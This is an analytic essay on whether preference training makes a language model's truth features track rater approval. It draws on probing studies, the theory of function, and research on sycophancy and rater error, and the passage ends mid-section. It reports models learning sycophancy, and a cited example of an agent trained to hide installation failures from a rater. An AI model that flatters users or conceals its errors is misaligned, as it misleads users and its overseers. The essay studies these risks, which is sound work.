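# Does preference training turn a language model's truth features into trackers of rater approval?

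## What truth features, preference training and functions are

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text from a very large body of writing. Their developers then train them further to give answers that people, or other models standing in for people, prefer. Researchers have found patterns in the models' internal activity that separate true statements from false ones. How the later training affects these patterns is partly an engineering question and partly a philosophical one, because the answer depends on what gives a part of a system one function rather than another.

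Suppose a language model has a pattern of internal activity that separates true sentences from false ones, and it correctly places "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" among the false ones. Its developers then train the model on ratings from people who nearly all think the wall is visible. These raters give high ratings to answers that confirm the misconception and low ratings to answers that correct it, and in time the model tells users that the wall is visible. The original pattern may well still be there, which raises the question of what its function is now.

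### Truth features and truth probes

A language model splits a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 numbers per token. A truth feature is a direction or pattern in those numbers that separates true statements from false ones. It forms during training without anyone designing it, and researchers look for it with a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations.

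Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow the usual recipe. They take sentences with known labels, such as "The city of Paris is in France", run each one through the model and record the activations at the final full stop, the one position that can draw on every word before it. They subtract the average activation and then fit a list of weights *w*, one per number, so that

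p(true) = σ(*w* · *h*)

Here *h* is the centred activation, *w* · *h* multiplies each number in *h* by its weight and adds up the results, and σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in activation space, which is the truth direction for that layer. Poulis and colleagues score the probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.0. They then apply the probe, unchanged, to sentences of a different kind.

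That last step catches features that only look like truth. A probe trained on affirmative sentences about cities was nearly perfect on similar sentences from the fourth layer on. On negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probe scored close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it ranked true sentences below false ones almost every time. A feature that tracked only whether a city and a country belong together would behave the same way, since "not" reverses the truth of the sentence but not the association. By the middle layers, the probe worked on both kinds of sentence. Truth directions for arithmetic and counting formed in later layers, and transfer weakened as the sentences took more steps to check. Poulis and colleagues conclude that linear truth directions are reliable mainly where the model only has to recall facts.

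Probes seem to transfer better across subject matter. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built sets of statements that are true or false by definition, by experience, by logic, within a work of fiction, or by common moral standards. In the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one of the five sets transferred well to the other four. "The model's truth feature" is therefore shorthand for a direction at some layer that separates true from false sentences over a particular range.

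### What a successful probe establishes

The philosopher Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives an exact account of what a good probe score licenses. Let *Z* be the label (true or false), *h* the activation, and *H* a measure of uncertainty. The information that the activations carry about the label is

I(*Z*; *h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*)

or the uncertainty about the label before one sees the activation minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected error, in the standard measure, can never fall below that remaining uncertainty. A low error thus proves that little uncertainty remains, and so that the activations carry information about truth. It proves nothing further. Harding asks for two more things before a pattern of activity counts as *representing* a property: the system must use the information in performing its task,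 and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the pattern to get the property wrong.

Representation requires use because a thing can carry information about much that it does not represent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the kind of ink available at the factory that printed it. People use the information about the streets to find their way and ignore the information about the ink, so the map represents only the streets. A probe can likewise detect information that a model carries but does not use. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that information a classifier can decode from a model need not play any causal role in what the model produces, and that a powerful classifier may work the property out for itself from surface cues. The second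 possibility is one reason researchers use linear probes. According to the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021), they have taken them to be more likely than complex probes to reveal features that the model itself uses.

Testing whether a model uses a truth feature requires an intervention. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) grades probes partly on manipulation, shifting the activations along the probe's direction and measuring the effect. Results are encouraging but uneven. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026), Mendozza and Søgaard used the four criteria for a belief-like representation from Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which are accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. They found that large models were strongly sensitive to truth and that pushing activations along the probe directions reliably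 changed behaviour, though coherence was only moderate. Ying and colleagues found that pushing along a direction specific to one kind of truth raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while pushing along the most general direction made performance slightly worse. A direction can apparently separate true from false across many domains without being what the model's answers depend on.

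Even a feature that the model uses may be mislabeled. "The city of Paris is in France" is true, but it is also common in print, almost universally believed, and acceptable to any rater. A probe that learns from such sentences cannot distinguish a truth feature from a feature for one of the other properties. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained their probes on 800 true and 800 false statements and grant that such probes may be tracking coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text. Only sentences that have one candidate property but not the other can show which one a feature tracks. To separate truth from rater approval, we need discriminating cases, which are rated cases in which the true answer differs from the answer raters would approve. The Great Wall question is a discriminating case for the raters imagined above,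 but it would not be one for a panel of astronauts if, as is likely, they approved the true answer.

### How preference training works

The process begins with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes this stage as mapping the statistical distribution of human language over trillions of tokens, most of them from the web. Pages from a general web crawl make up 85.3 percent of Dolma, an open training corpus of three trillion tokens. A corpus like that presumably contains both the Great Wall myth and its debunkings, so predicting the text well requires some knowledge of what is true, what people wrongly believe, and which kinds of writer make each kind of claim.

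Developers next fine-tune the base model on supervised examples, which pair requests with good answers for it to imitate. They then collect comparisons in which a rater marks the better of two answers the model gave to the same request. Asking people to judge every answer the model writes during training would cost far too much. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, in its account of OpenAI's early instruction-following model InstructGPT, that developers instead train a reward model on the human feedback and use it to supply the rewards. A reward model takes a request and an answer and returns a number that is high when raters would probably like the answer. As the language model changes, developers can update the reward model with feedback on the language model's new answers.

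In the optimization stage, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable. Without a constraint, this could move the model far from where it started, towards odd text that the reward model happens to score well, so the quantity that training maximizes usually includes a penalty. *DéjàQ* (2026), which uses automatically checked rewards, gives the common form as the average reward minus a constant times a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, typically the model at the start of this stage. Both the reward and the penalty depend on the model's outputs, and the formula doesn't refer to a truth feature or anything else inside the network, so the ratings can affect such a feature only through the answers it helps to produce.

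The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the chosen output more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the starting model. *C2* (2026) uses DPO to train a model that writes grading rubrics, on pairs of rubrics with one chosen and one rejected.

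Human comparisons are now one of several training signals. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists the move to AI-generated feedback among the main developments in RLHF. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discusses two alternatives to human feedback. One is the verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking an answer, for example against a known solution. The other is the rubric, a list of explicit criteria that an AI judge uses to score an open-ended answer. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes hybrids that combine model judgments and program checks into one reward, and cites recent technical reports on large models as a sign that such signals matter in practice. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trains a separate expert model for each domain, such as mathematics or coding,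 first on supervised examples and then with reward models suited to the domain's criteria for success. It then trains a single model to imitate the experts. People still take part in the process. In the July 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its paid workers, alongside post-training that aims at the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution.

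The mixture matters for the Great Wall model because its parts reward different things. A unit test runs a piece of code and checks the result, so it passes or fails regardless of what anyone believes. Human comparisons and AI judges reward whatever the rater or judge accepts. An AI judge that learned from the same web pages may share the same myths, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* notes that rubric rewards depend heavily on the quality of the verifier. Rewards can also be openly social. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains models on preferences derived from citations, which record what a scientific community took up. If a model uses one truth feature in all these settings, then unit tests and mistaken raters both shape it.

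### Functions and the possibility of error

A heart reliably pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Doctors can learn a good deal from the noise, but the heart's function is to pump. The theory of function most popular among philosophers who apply the notion to the mind explains this difference by history. Roughly, an item's function is what it, or things of its type, were selected for, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. Hearts persisted because they pumped blood, and the noise was a side effect. The theory also rules out effects that are useful only by luck. For example, noses hold up glasses, but that isn't why noses exist, as the same encyclopedia's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) points out.

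Something can have a function, in this sense, even when it can't perform it. A pineal gland that can no longer secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why it counts as malfunctioning and not just as a different sort of gland. Theories of representation borrow this standard because representations must be able to be wrong, and correlation alone doesn't make that possible. On the crude view that a mental symbol stands for whatever causes it, crumpled paper that someone takes for a cat becomes part of what their CAT symbol means, so they have made no mistake. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) reports a related consequence in the work of the philosopher Fred Dretske, for whom a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. If representing were only carrying information in this strict sense, misrepresentation could not occur.

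Looser, statistical notions of information allow mismatches but do not explain why a mismatch should count as a mistake. A feature that agrees with truth on 95 sentences out of 100 also agrees perfectly with another property, truth with those five exceptions. The correlations give no reason to prefer the description on which the five are errors, but the feature's function can. If the feature persisted because it tracked truth, the five are failures to perform its function, whereas if it persisted because it tracked what raters accept, some of them may be successes.

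The selection that confers a function can be something other than natural selection over generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that David Papineau appeals to learning and Dretske to conditioning. Machine training may also qualify, since it strengthens some internal patterns and weakens others according to their effects on the output, although philosophers disagree about how wide a range of processes to count. The natural proposal is that a truth feature in a base model formed and lasted because tracking truth helped to predict text. Preference training then applies a different standard of success. Harding points out that current language models go through pretraining and tuning with different objectives, so it is not obvious which process sets the task by which to judge a model's parts.

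Some philosophers define function without reference to history. Robert Cummins defines a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of the larger system, which one can in principle work out from how the system runs today. He knowingly gives up the notion of malfunction, so a heart that cannot circulate enough blood because of a hole in its wall lacks that function. Applied to a language model, his account makes a feature's current function depend on the model's present wiring, and under it the feature cannot perform its function badly.

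### Re-functioning and rerouting

A trait's function can change. Penguins' flippers evolved from forelimbs that were selected for flight, but they no longer have that function. Similarly, a model's feature is re-functioned when it had one function and acquires another through later selection. Training on the Great Wall ratings might re-function a truth feature by keeping and reshaping it because it predicts approval well.

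Preference training might also leave a truth feature alone and change how later processing uses it. In this case, called rerouting, the feature keeps its function. The part of a system that uses a representation to produce behaviour is its consumer, and one representation can have very different consumers. *Representation in large language models* gives the example of a traveller who lines up a map of Toronto with its compass rose pointing the wrong way. The traveller reliably gets lost, even though the map is accurate.

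Training a model to play a character can change its statements a great deal while barely moving its truth readings. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play each of a set of characters, including Charles Darwin, with 300 question-and-answer examples per character. The model took on the character's identity in about 98 percent of tests. They then probed it on false statements that the character's contemporaries believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, fine-tuning raised the readings for these statements by only 0.05. Other kinds of training produced larger shifts. A method that includes DPO produced a shift of 0.12. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly, shifted false claims about historical evils by 0.28. None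 of these models learned from raters with a misconception. Even the DPO step used another model's in-character answers as the preferred ones. The results therefore don't show whether training on ratings tends to move a model's truth readings or mainly changes its statements.

There are therefore three possible answers for the model that now affirms the Great Wall myth. One is that the feature still tracks truth and the rest of the model relies on it as before. If the feature now places the Great Wall sentence on the true side, it is in error, as a person is when they pick up a false belief. The ratings would have taught the model something false about the Great Wall without changing the feature's function.

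The feature may instead now track approval. Its reading on the Great Wall sentence could be exactly the same, and it would be correct, because these raters do accept the sentence. To distinguish this from a simple error, one has to test the feature on the raters' other misconceptions, including ones that never came up in training. A feature that tracks approval should match the raters' views on those too, whereas a truth feature that has learned one mistake should not.

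Alternatively, the feature may still track truth, while later layers, shaped by the ratings, produce the approved answer. A truth probe would then classify the Great Wall sentence as false, whereas it would classify the sentence as true if the feature had come to track approval.

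## How ratings change what a model says, and what raters reward

The ratings made the Great Wall model answer "yes, you can see it" more often and "no, you can't" less often, and any changes they caused inside the model came about through this shift in its answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives how large such a shift should be. The paper is about sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but most of the derivation holds for any property of an answer, including whether it is true.

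### From comparisons to rewards

Raters supply comparisons, whereas training needs a number for each answer. Developers usually get from one to the other with the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every answer *y* to a request *x* has a score r(*x*, *y*), and that raters prefer *y* to another answer *y′* with probability

P(*y* over *y′*) = σ(r(*x*, *y*) − r(*x*, *y′*))

Here σ is the same function as in the truth probe. When two answers have equal scores, raters prefer each one half the time. The difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one answer to the other. If raters prefer an answer 90 percent of the time, the odds are 9 to 1, so its score is ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than the other answer's. If they prefer it 40 percent of the time, its score is about 0.4 lower.

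Training a reward model means finding the scores that best fit the raters' choices. These scores depend only on how often each answer wins, so they are the same whether raters chose an answer because it was true or because it merely sounded true.

### How training reweights a model's answers

For the optimization stage, Shapira and colleagues write the constant on the penalty for moving away from the starting model as 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty and harder optimization. For any one request, the best possible result has a simple form:

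π_trained(*y* | *x*) = π_start(*y* | *x*) · e^(β r(*x*, *y*)) / Z

π_start is the probability that the model gave answer *y* before preference training. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In this idealized picture, training adds no new answers. It only makes some of the answers the model could already give more likely and others less likely. Actual training comes close to this at best, since it works from a limited number of comparisons and adjusts one network that handles every request.

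When there are only two possible answers, the formula can be written using odds. If the starting model's odds of giving the true answer are *a*, and the raters' odds of preferring it are *b*, the trained model's odds of giving it are *a* × *b*^β.

Suppose that a model answering a set of questions gives the true answer 60 percent of the time and a false but convincing one the other 40 percent, so its odds of truth are 1.5. On easy questions, raters prefer the true answer in 90 percent of comparisons, which is odds of 9. With β = 3, training multiplies the model's odds by 9³ = 729, and it now answers truly about 99.9 percent of the time. On hard questions, raters prefer the true answer in only 40 percent of comparisons, which is odds of 2/3. Training then multiplies the model's odds by (2/3)³ = 8/27, and the share of true answers falls from 60 percent to about 31 percent.

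If 30 percent of the questions are hard, overall truthfulness rises from 60 to 79 percent. A developer who looked only at that figure would see a clear improvement and miss the collapse on the hard questions.

### The covariance rule and its counterpart in biology

Shapira and colleagues' first theorem covers any number of answers. Let *g* be a property of answers, for instance 1 if the answer is false and 0 if it is true. Then

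(average of *g* after training) − (average of *g* before) = Cov(*g*, e^(βr)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, taken over the starting model's answers. A property becomes more common exactly when the answers that have it tend to carry the larger weights e^(βr).

This formula has the same form as George Price's equation in evolutionary biology. Price's equation gives the change in a trait's average value from one generation to the next as the covariance between the trait and fitness, divided by mean fitness, plus a term for offspring that differ from their parents. In preference training, e^(βr) replaces fitness and Z replaces mean fitness. The extra term drops out because an answer keeps its properties when its probability changes. The population here consists of possible answers to a request, not parts of the network such as truth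 features.

The hard questions illustrate the rule. If the true answer's score is 0, the false answer's is ln 1.5, so with β = 3 their weights are 1 and 3.375. Z is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3.375 = 1.95, and the covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × (3.375 − 1) = 0.57. Dividing the covariance by Z gives 0.29, which raises the share of false answers from 40 percent to 69 percent, as before.

The product 0.4 × 0.6 in that calculation is the share of false answers times the share of true ones. It is largest when the model is evenly split and approaches zero as the model becomes certain, so ratings can't amplify a false answer that the model never gives. A model that gives it 1 percent of the time moves only to 3.3 percent under the same raters and the same β. Stronger training weakens this protection, and with β = 10 the 1 percent becomes 37 percent. For the same reason, raters who know better can't easily correct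 a model that almost always affirms a myth.

### Predictable and random error

Raters on the hard questions were wrong in a consistent direction. Suppose instead that they are careless, preferring the true answer 90 percent of the time when they pay attention but guessing on three-quarters of the comparisons. The true answer then wins 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 50 = 60 percent of comparisons. Even with this much guessing, training raises the share of true answers from 60 to about 84 percent.

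| Questions | Raters prefer the true answer | True answers before training | With β = 3 | With β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 60% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Hard, random error | 60% | 60% | 84% | 99% |
| Hard, predictable error | 40% | 60% | 31% | 3% |

Random error moves the raters' preference towards 50 percent but not past it, so it only slows selection for truth, whereas predictable error reverses it. The last column shows that harder training overcomes random error but makes the effect of predictable error worse. Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct predictable error either, because the reward model only learns the raters' actual preferences more exactly. Having several raters judge each pair doesn't solve the problem, since, as the survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) points out, all the annotators of an item may agree and be mistaken.

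Real ratings contain both random noise and systematic error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the scores each person gave to pairs of similar prompts. In PRISM, a widely used set of human ratings, the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs. In PluriHarms, another set, the figure was about a third. Similar prompts can deserve different scores, so some of these differences are not errors, but they suggest a good deal of noise. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues from the history of machine translation that ratings collected without clear guidance are noisy and also introduce systematic errors into the models trained on them.

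The worked example also shows how much a model can gain by tracking approval instead of truth. Suppose one model always gives the true answer and another always gives whichever answer raters are more likely to approve. Each answer competes against the alternative, and 30 percent of the questions are hard in the predictable way. Raters prefer the true answer 90 percent of the time on easy questions and 40 percent of the time on these hard ones. The truthful model therefore wins 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 = 75 percent of its comparisons, and the approval-seeking model wins 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81 percent. Both models give the same answers to the easy questions, so the whole 6-point gap comes from the hard ones, which are the discriminating cases.

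In general, the gap is *h* × (1 − 2*q*), where *h* is the share of discriminating cases and *q* is the fraction of those cases in which the true answer wins. If only 3 percent of questions were discriminating cases, the gap would shrink to 0.6 points. Seeking approval also requires predicting where raters go wrong, which always telling the truth does not. A model that could not tell hard questions from easy ones and gave the convincing false answer to all of them would win only 25 percent of its comparisons.

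### How a bias in ratings becomes a bias in the reward

Real requests have many possible true and false answers, and raters like some of them much better than others. Shapira and colleagues therefore ask what feature of the ratings determines the direction of the shift. They compare answers that agree with a user's false belief with answers that correct it. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average over the pairs. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, this average equals the difference in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers. So if raters favor agreement on average, the reward favors it by the same amount, and light training makes agreement more common. If the choices fit the model only roughly, the raters' bias must exceed a margin that grows with the misfit to have this effect.

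The average log-odds of a false answer beating a true one can be negative even when false answers win most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten of a model's false answers are plausible and beat the true answer 60 percent of the time, while the tenth is absurd and wins 1 percent of the time. False answers then win 54 percent of comparisons, but the absurd ones lose so badly that the average log-odds are slightly negative. Very light training therefore makes false answers a little rarer. With stronger training, at β = 3, the absurd answers almost vanish, the plausible ones multiply, and the share of false answers rises from its original 40 percent to 67 percent. Shapira and colleagues prove both that a majority preference can fail to produce a reward gap and that the direction of the shift can change as optimization gets stronger. A check early in training may therefore be misleading about whether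 further training will make false answers more or less common.

They suggest that the bias may arise because raters find agreement more supportive or because raters share the user's false belief. They conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers.

One study measured how often real reward models favour the wrong answer, using factual questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, adapted so that the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, and the correcting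 answers scored higher on the rest. The fractions were similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better in this respect.

To test whether these gaps predict behaviour, they drew *N* answers from a model that had not yet had preference training and kept the one with the highest reward. In this method, called best-of-*N*, a larger *N* acts much like a larger β. As *N* grew, the chosen answer endorsed the user's mistake more often on questions where the reward had favoured agreement, and less often on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than before it.

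The estimate of 30 to 40 percent is less reliable than the best-of-*N* test of its predictions. Shapira and colleagues used different instructions to produce the agreeing and the correcting answers and did not control for length or tone, so the reward models may have given higher scores partly for an encouraging style. In the best-of-*N* test, the model answered without those instructions, and the measured gaps still predicted which way its answers would move.

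They also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop the amplification, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. In the two-answer example, the right amount for a hard question is ln 1.5, which equals the raters' bias. But developers must know which beliefs are false to apply this penalty, and on hard questions the raters may not have known this.

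### How well raters judge factual accuracy

Under the theory, the answer depends on how raters behave in discriminating cases. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports some of the most direct measurements. One group of crowdworkers checked model outputs (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides) for specific errors, and another group rated the same outputs for overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors also lowered it, but by much less. The raters may have cared about the facts but not noticed the errors.

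A second experiment suggests that they often didn't. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models answer the same kinds of request in different styles, including a cautious, uncertain one and an authoritative, persuasive one. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the outputs, and the three researchers carefully checked 300 of the outputs themselves. The shares of outputs with a factual error, excluding refusals, were as follows:

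| Style of the output | Crowdworkers found an error | The researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers missed most of the errors. They found the fewest in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. Predictable rater error of this kind reverses selection, because fitting a reward to these judgements would make an assertive tone count as a sign of accuracy. The cautious outputs may have contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

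The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. The 300 checked outputs covered five styles, with about 60 outputs each, so the difference between 12.5 and 24.6 percent amounts to only a few errors. The researchers also acknowledge that their own judgements were not strictly unbiased. The direction of the gap between the two groups is more certain, since the crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers in all five styles, by between 5 and 22 percentage points. Complex language did not mislead the crowdworkers in the same way. Their estimates of factual errors hardly changed with complexity, although the researchers found fewer errors in the more complex outputs.

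The raters' general impression of an answer also affected their judgement of its facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an output that belonged to a different request. The crowdworkers rated these outputs lower more than 97 percent of the time, so they were nearly always paying attention. But they also marked them as less factual, despite instructions to judge the facts regardless of the request. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality were strongly correlated, at 0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This can't show whether an assertive tone raised the quality scores or better answers sounded more assertive.

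### What raters cannot see or have no time to check

Even a careful rater can make mistakes when they can't see the relevant facts. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Bradley–Terry model to this case. The rater sees only part of what a language model did, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever course of action seems better given that belief. Training on such ratings maximizes how good the language model's behaviour looks to the rater, which can differ from how good it is.

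In one of their examples, an AI agent installs two pieces of software while the rater reads a log. The second installation may fail, and the agent can add a command that hides error messages. When the log contains nothing about the second installation, the rater has to guess whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely enough, the rater prefers this log to one that shows an error, and training teaches the agent to hide its errors. The agent would not have this incentive if the rater were more suspicious.

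Too much suspicion also causes problems. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no trace in the log, and a rater who suspects failure when the log shows nothing teaches the agent to produce long reports that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues prove that these are the two basic ways to go wrong when what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened. Compared with a truly optimal model that the ratings would not pick, a model that is optimal only by the ratings must make the rater overestimate it more, give up real value to make the rater underestimate it less, or both. They extend the argument to DPO, since it learns from the same comparisons.

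These are proofs and small simulations with artificial raters, so they show what incomplete information can do, but not how often it misleads people. In the simulations, giving the learning algorithm the rater's exact beliefs restored the best behaviour in three of four settings. In the fourth, the ratings did not contain enough information to work out what the rater wanted. Outside a simulation, developers would first have to find out what each rater believes about the things the rater can't see.

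Lack of time can have the same effect, because a rater with no time to check a fact may not be able to tell whether it is true. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to look up doubtful facts on Wikipedia or Google. They paid £0.60 for each pair of outputs, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, so that worker spent less than three minutes checking two outputs for seven kinds of error. They did not vary the time, so their results can't show how many more errors a slower rater would have caught. Volunteers may take even less care. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that some users may not read both answers carefully before voting, or may go by length, tone or formatting. It attributes many such biases to ordinary human judgement rather than annotation mistakes, and so says they are likely to be hard to remove when collecting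 the data.

### Length and citations

The effect of length on ratings varies a good deal with who is rating and what they are rating. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from members of the public who put their own questions to two anonymous chatbots with web search. When the difference in length was added to a Bradley–Terry model, its coefficient was 0.334, where 0 would mean that length made no difference. For simple factual questions, the coefficient was 0.156. In *SciArena* (2025), where researchers compare answers to scientific questions, it was 0.141. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) found that the longer reply won in only 52.9 percent of 8,552 pairs from HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons published by Anthropic. Raters therefore tend to prefer longer answers, but the preference is often weak,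 and it isn't always a mistake, since a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs.

Citations are closer to the question of truth, because they are meant to show that a claim has support. Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to check, for about 800 of their conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. Users favoured answers with more supporting citations (coefficient 0.285) and, almost as strongly, answers with more irrelevant ones (0.273). The analysis is correlational, and answers with many citations may be better in other respects, but the similar coefficients suggest that many users did not follow the links.

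Expert raters seem harder to impress with citations. The researchers who rated answers in *SciArena* clearly preferred citations that were relevant and supported the right claims. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons, controlling for length and content. An answer with more citations than its rival was less likely to win, by 3.5 percentage points for each standard deviation of difference, while an answer that drew on a wider variety of sources was slightly more likely to win. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, annotators who had doctorates or were working towards them were less likely to prefer answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists. The annotators in both sets had access to the cited sources. These studies differ from Search Arena in expertise, access and subject matter, so they can't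 show which of these factors explains the different results. They do indicate that the same false or unsupported answer can be a case where truth and approval differ for one group of raters but not for another.

### What preference data reward

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm to find which differences between answers affect raters' choices, whereas the studies so far test for a bias suspected in advance. The researchers turned both answers in each comparison into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two lists. This is a network that breaks such lists into a small number of recurring components. A language model described each component in words, and the researchers estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

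Across seven widely used datasets, the results depended heavily on who did the rating. On LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. Reddit users favoured definitive answers by 8 points, but the annotators in PRISM marked down definitive opinions by the same amount. Developers often mix datasets, and Movva and colleagues warn that the mixture may send contradictory signals.

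A preference for definite answers would be harmless if definite answers were more often right, but the study was not designed to test whether they are. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those on mathematics and coding, partly because correctness might dominate the ratings. Their results therefore show which surface qualities raters reward when the truth is unclear or irrelevant, but not how often raters choose an answer with those qualities over a true one, which is the quantity *q* in the worked example.

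### Biases of AI raters

Much of the feedback in current training comes from reward models and AI judges, whose biases may differ from people's. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that one quality (length, list formatting, technical jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user) increased while the rest stayed roughly the same. They then compared the preferences of four reward models and three commercial models acting as judges with the majority view of three people on 100 pairs of answers for each quality.

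Overall, the preference models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of the pairs. For the reward models, disagreement was highest on jargon and vagueness, at over 50 percent. It was about 15 percent on list formatting, because people liked lists too. The AI judges chose the more flattering answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people were evenly split.

The reward models seem to have exaggerated weak patterns in their training data. In a sample of 2,500 of the human comparisons used to train them, when only one of two answers used jargon, people chose that answer 54.4 percent of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the five qualities correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. A reward model can therefore introduce predictable errors that its human raters did not make. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the reward models' disagreement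 with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent by adding training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated quality was marked as worse.

Hou and colleagues found a similar pattern with citations. They gave the *SciArena* comparisons to four open models, one of them trained to judge answers. All four favoured answers with a wider variety of sources by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the human researchers, although the models could not open any of the sources. The model trained as a judge also penalized answers with many citations by 12.8 points, compared with 3.5 for the human researchers.

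The AI judges' decisions were also stable. When Hou and colleagues added an instruction meant to counter the preference for longer answers, each judge made the same choice as before in at least 97 percent of cases. Errors this consistent do not cancel out over many comparisons, so when such a judge prefers a false answer, training on its ratings will make that answer more common.

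## Whether selection by raters makes a feature represent truth, rater belief or approval

When a truth feature helps produce answers that raters choose, training tends to keep the feature and strengthen the connections that use it. According to selection theories, a part gets its function in this way. Many philosophers think that a representation's function also determines its content, or what it represents and therefore what would make it right or wrong. But raters may choose an answer because it is true, because they believe it or because they like it, and each reason suggests a different content for the feature.

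### Three candidate contents

If a feature gives a high reading for a statement *p*, the reading could represent that *p* is true, that the raters believe *p*, or that the raters would approve of an answer asserting *p*. All three hold for "Paris is in France", but for some other statements only one or two do.

| Answer | Is it true? | Do raters believe it? | Do raters approve of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
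| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Great Wall is visible from the Moon | No | Yes | Yes |
| An invented date for an obscure treaty, with a citation | No | No opinion | Yes |
| A blunt warning that the user's business plan will fail, as it will | Yes | Yes | No |

The Great Wall answer separates truth from what the raters believe and approve. The treaty and business-plan answers separate belief from approval. The raters don't know when the treaty was signed and reward the answer for looking well sourced. Miroyan and colleagues similarly found that users favoured irrelevant citations almost as strongly as supporting ones. The raters know the warning about the business plan is right, but they prefer a kinder reply.

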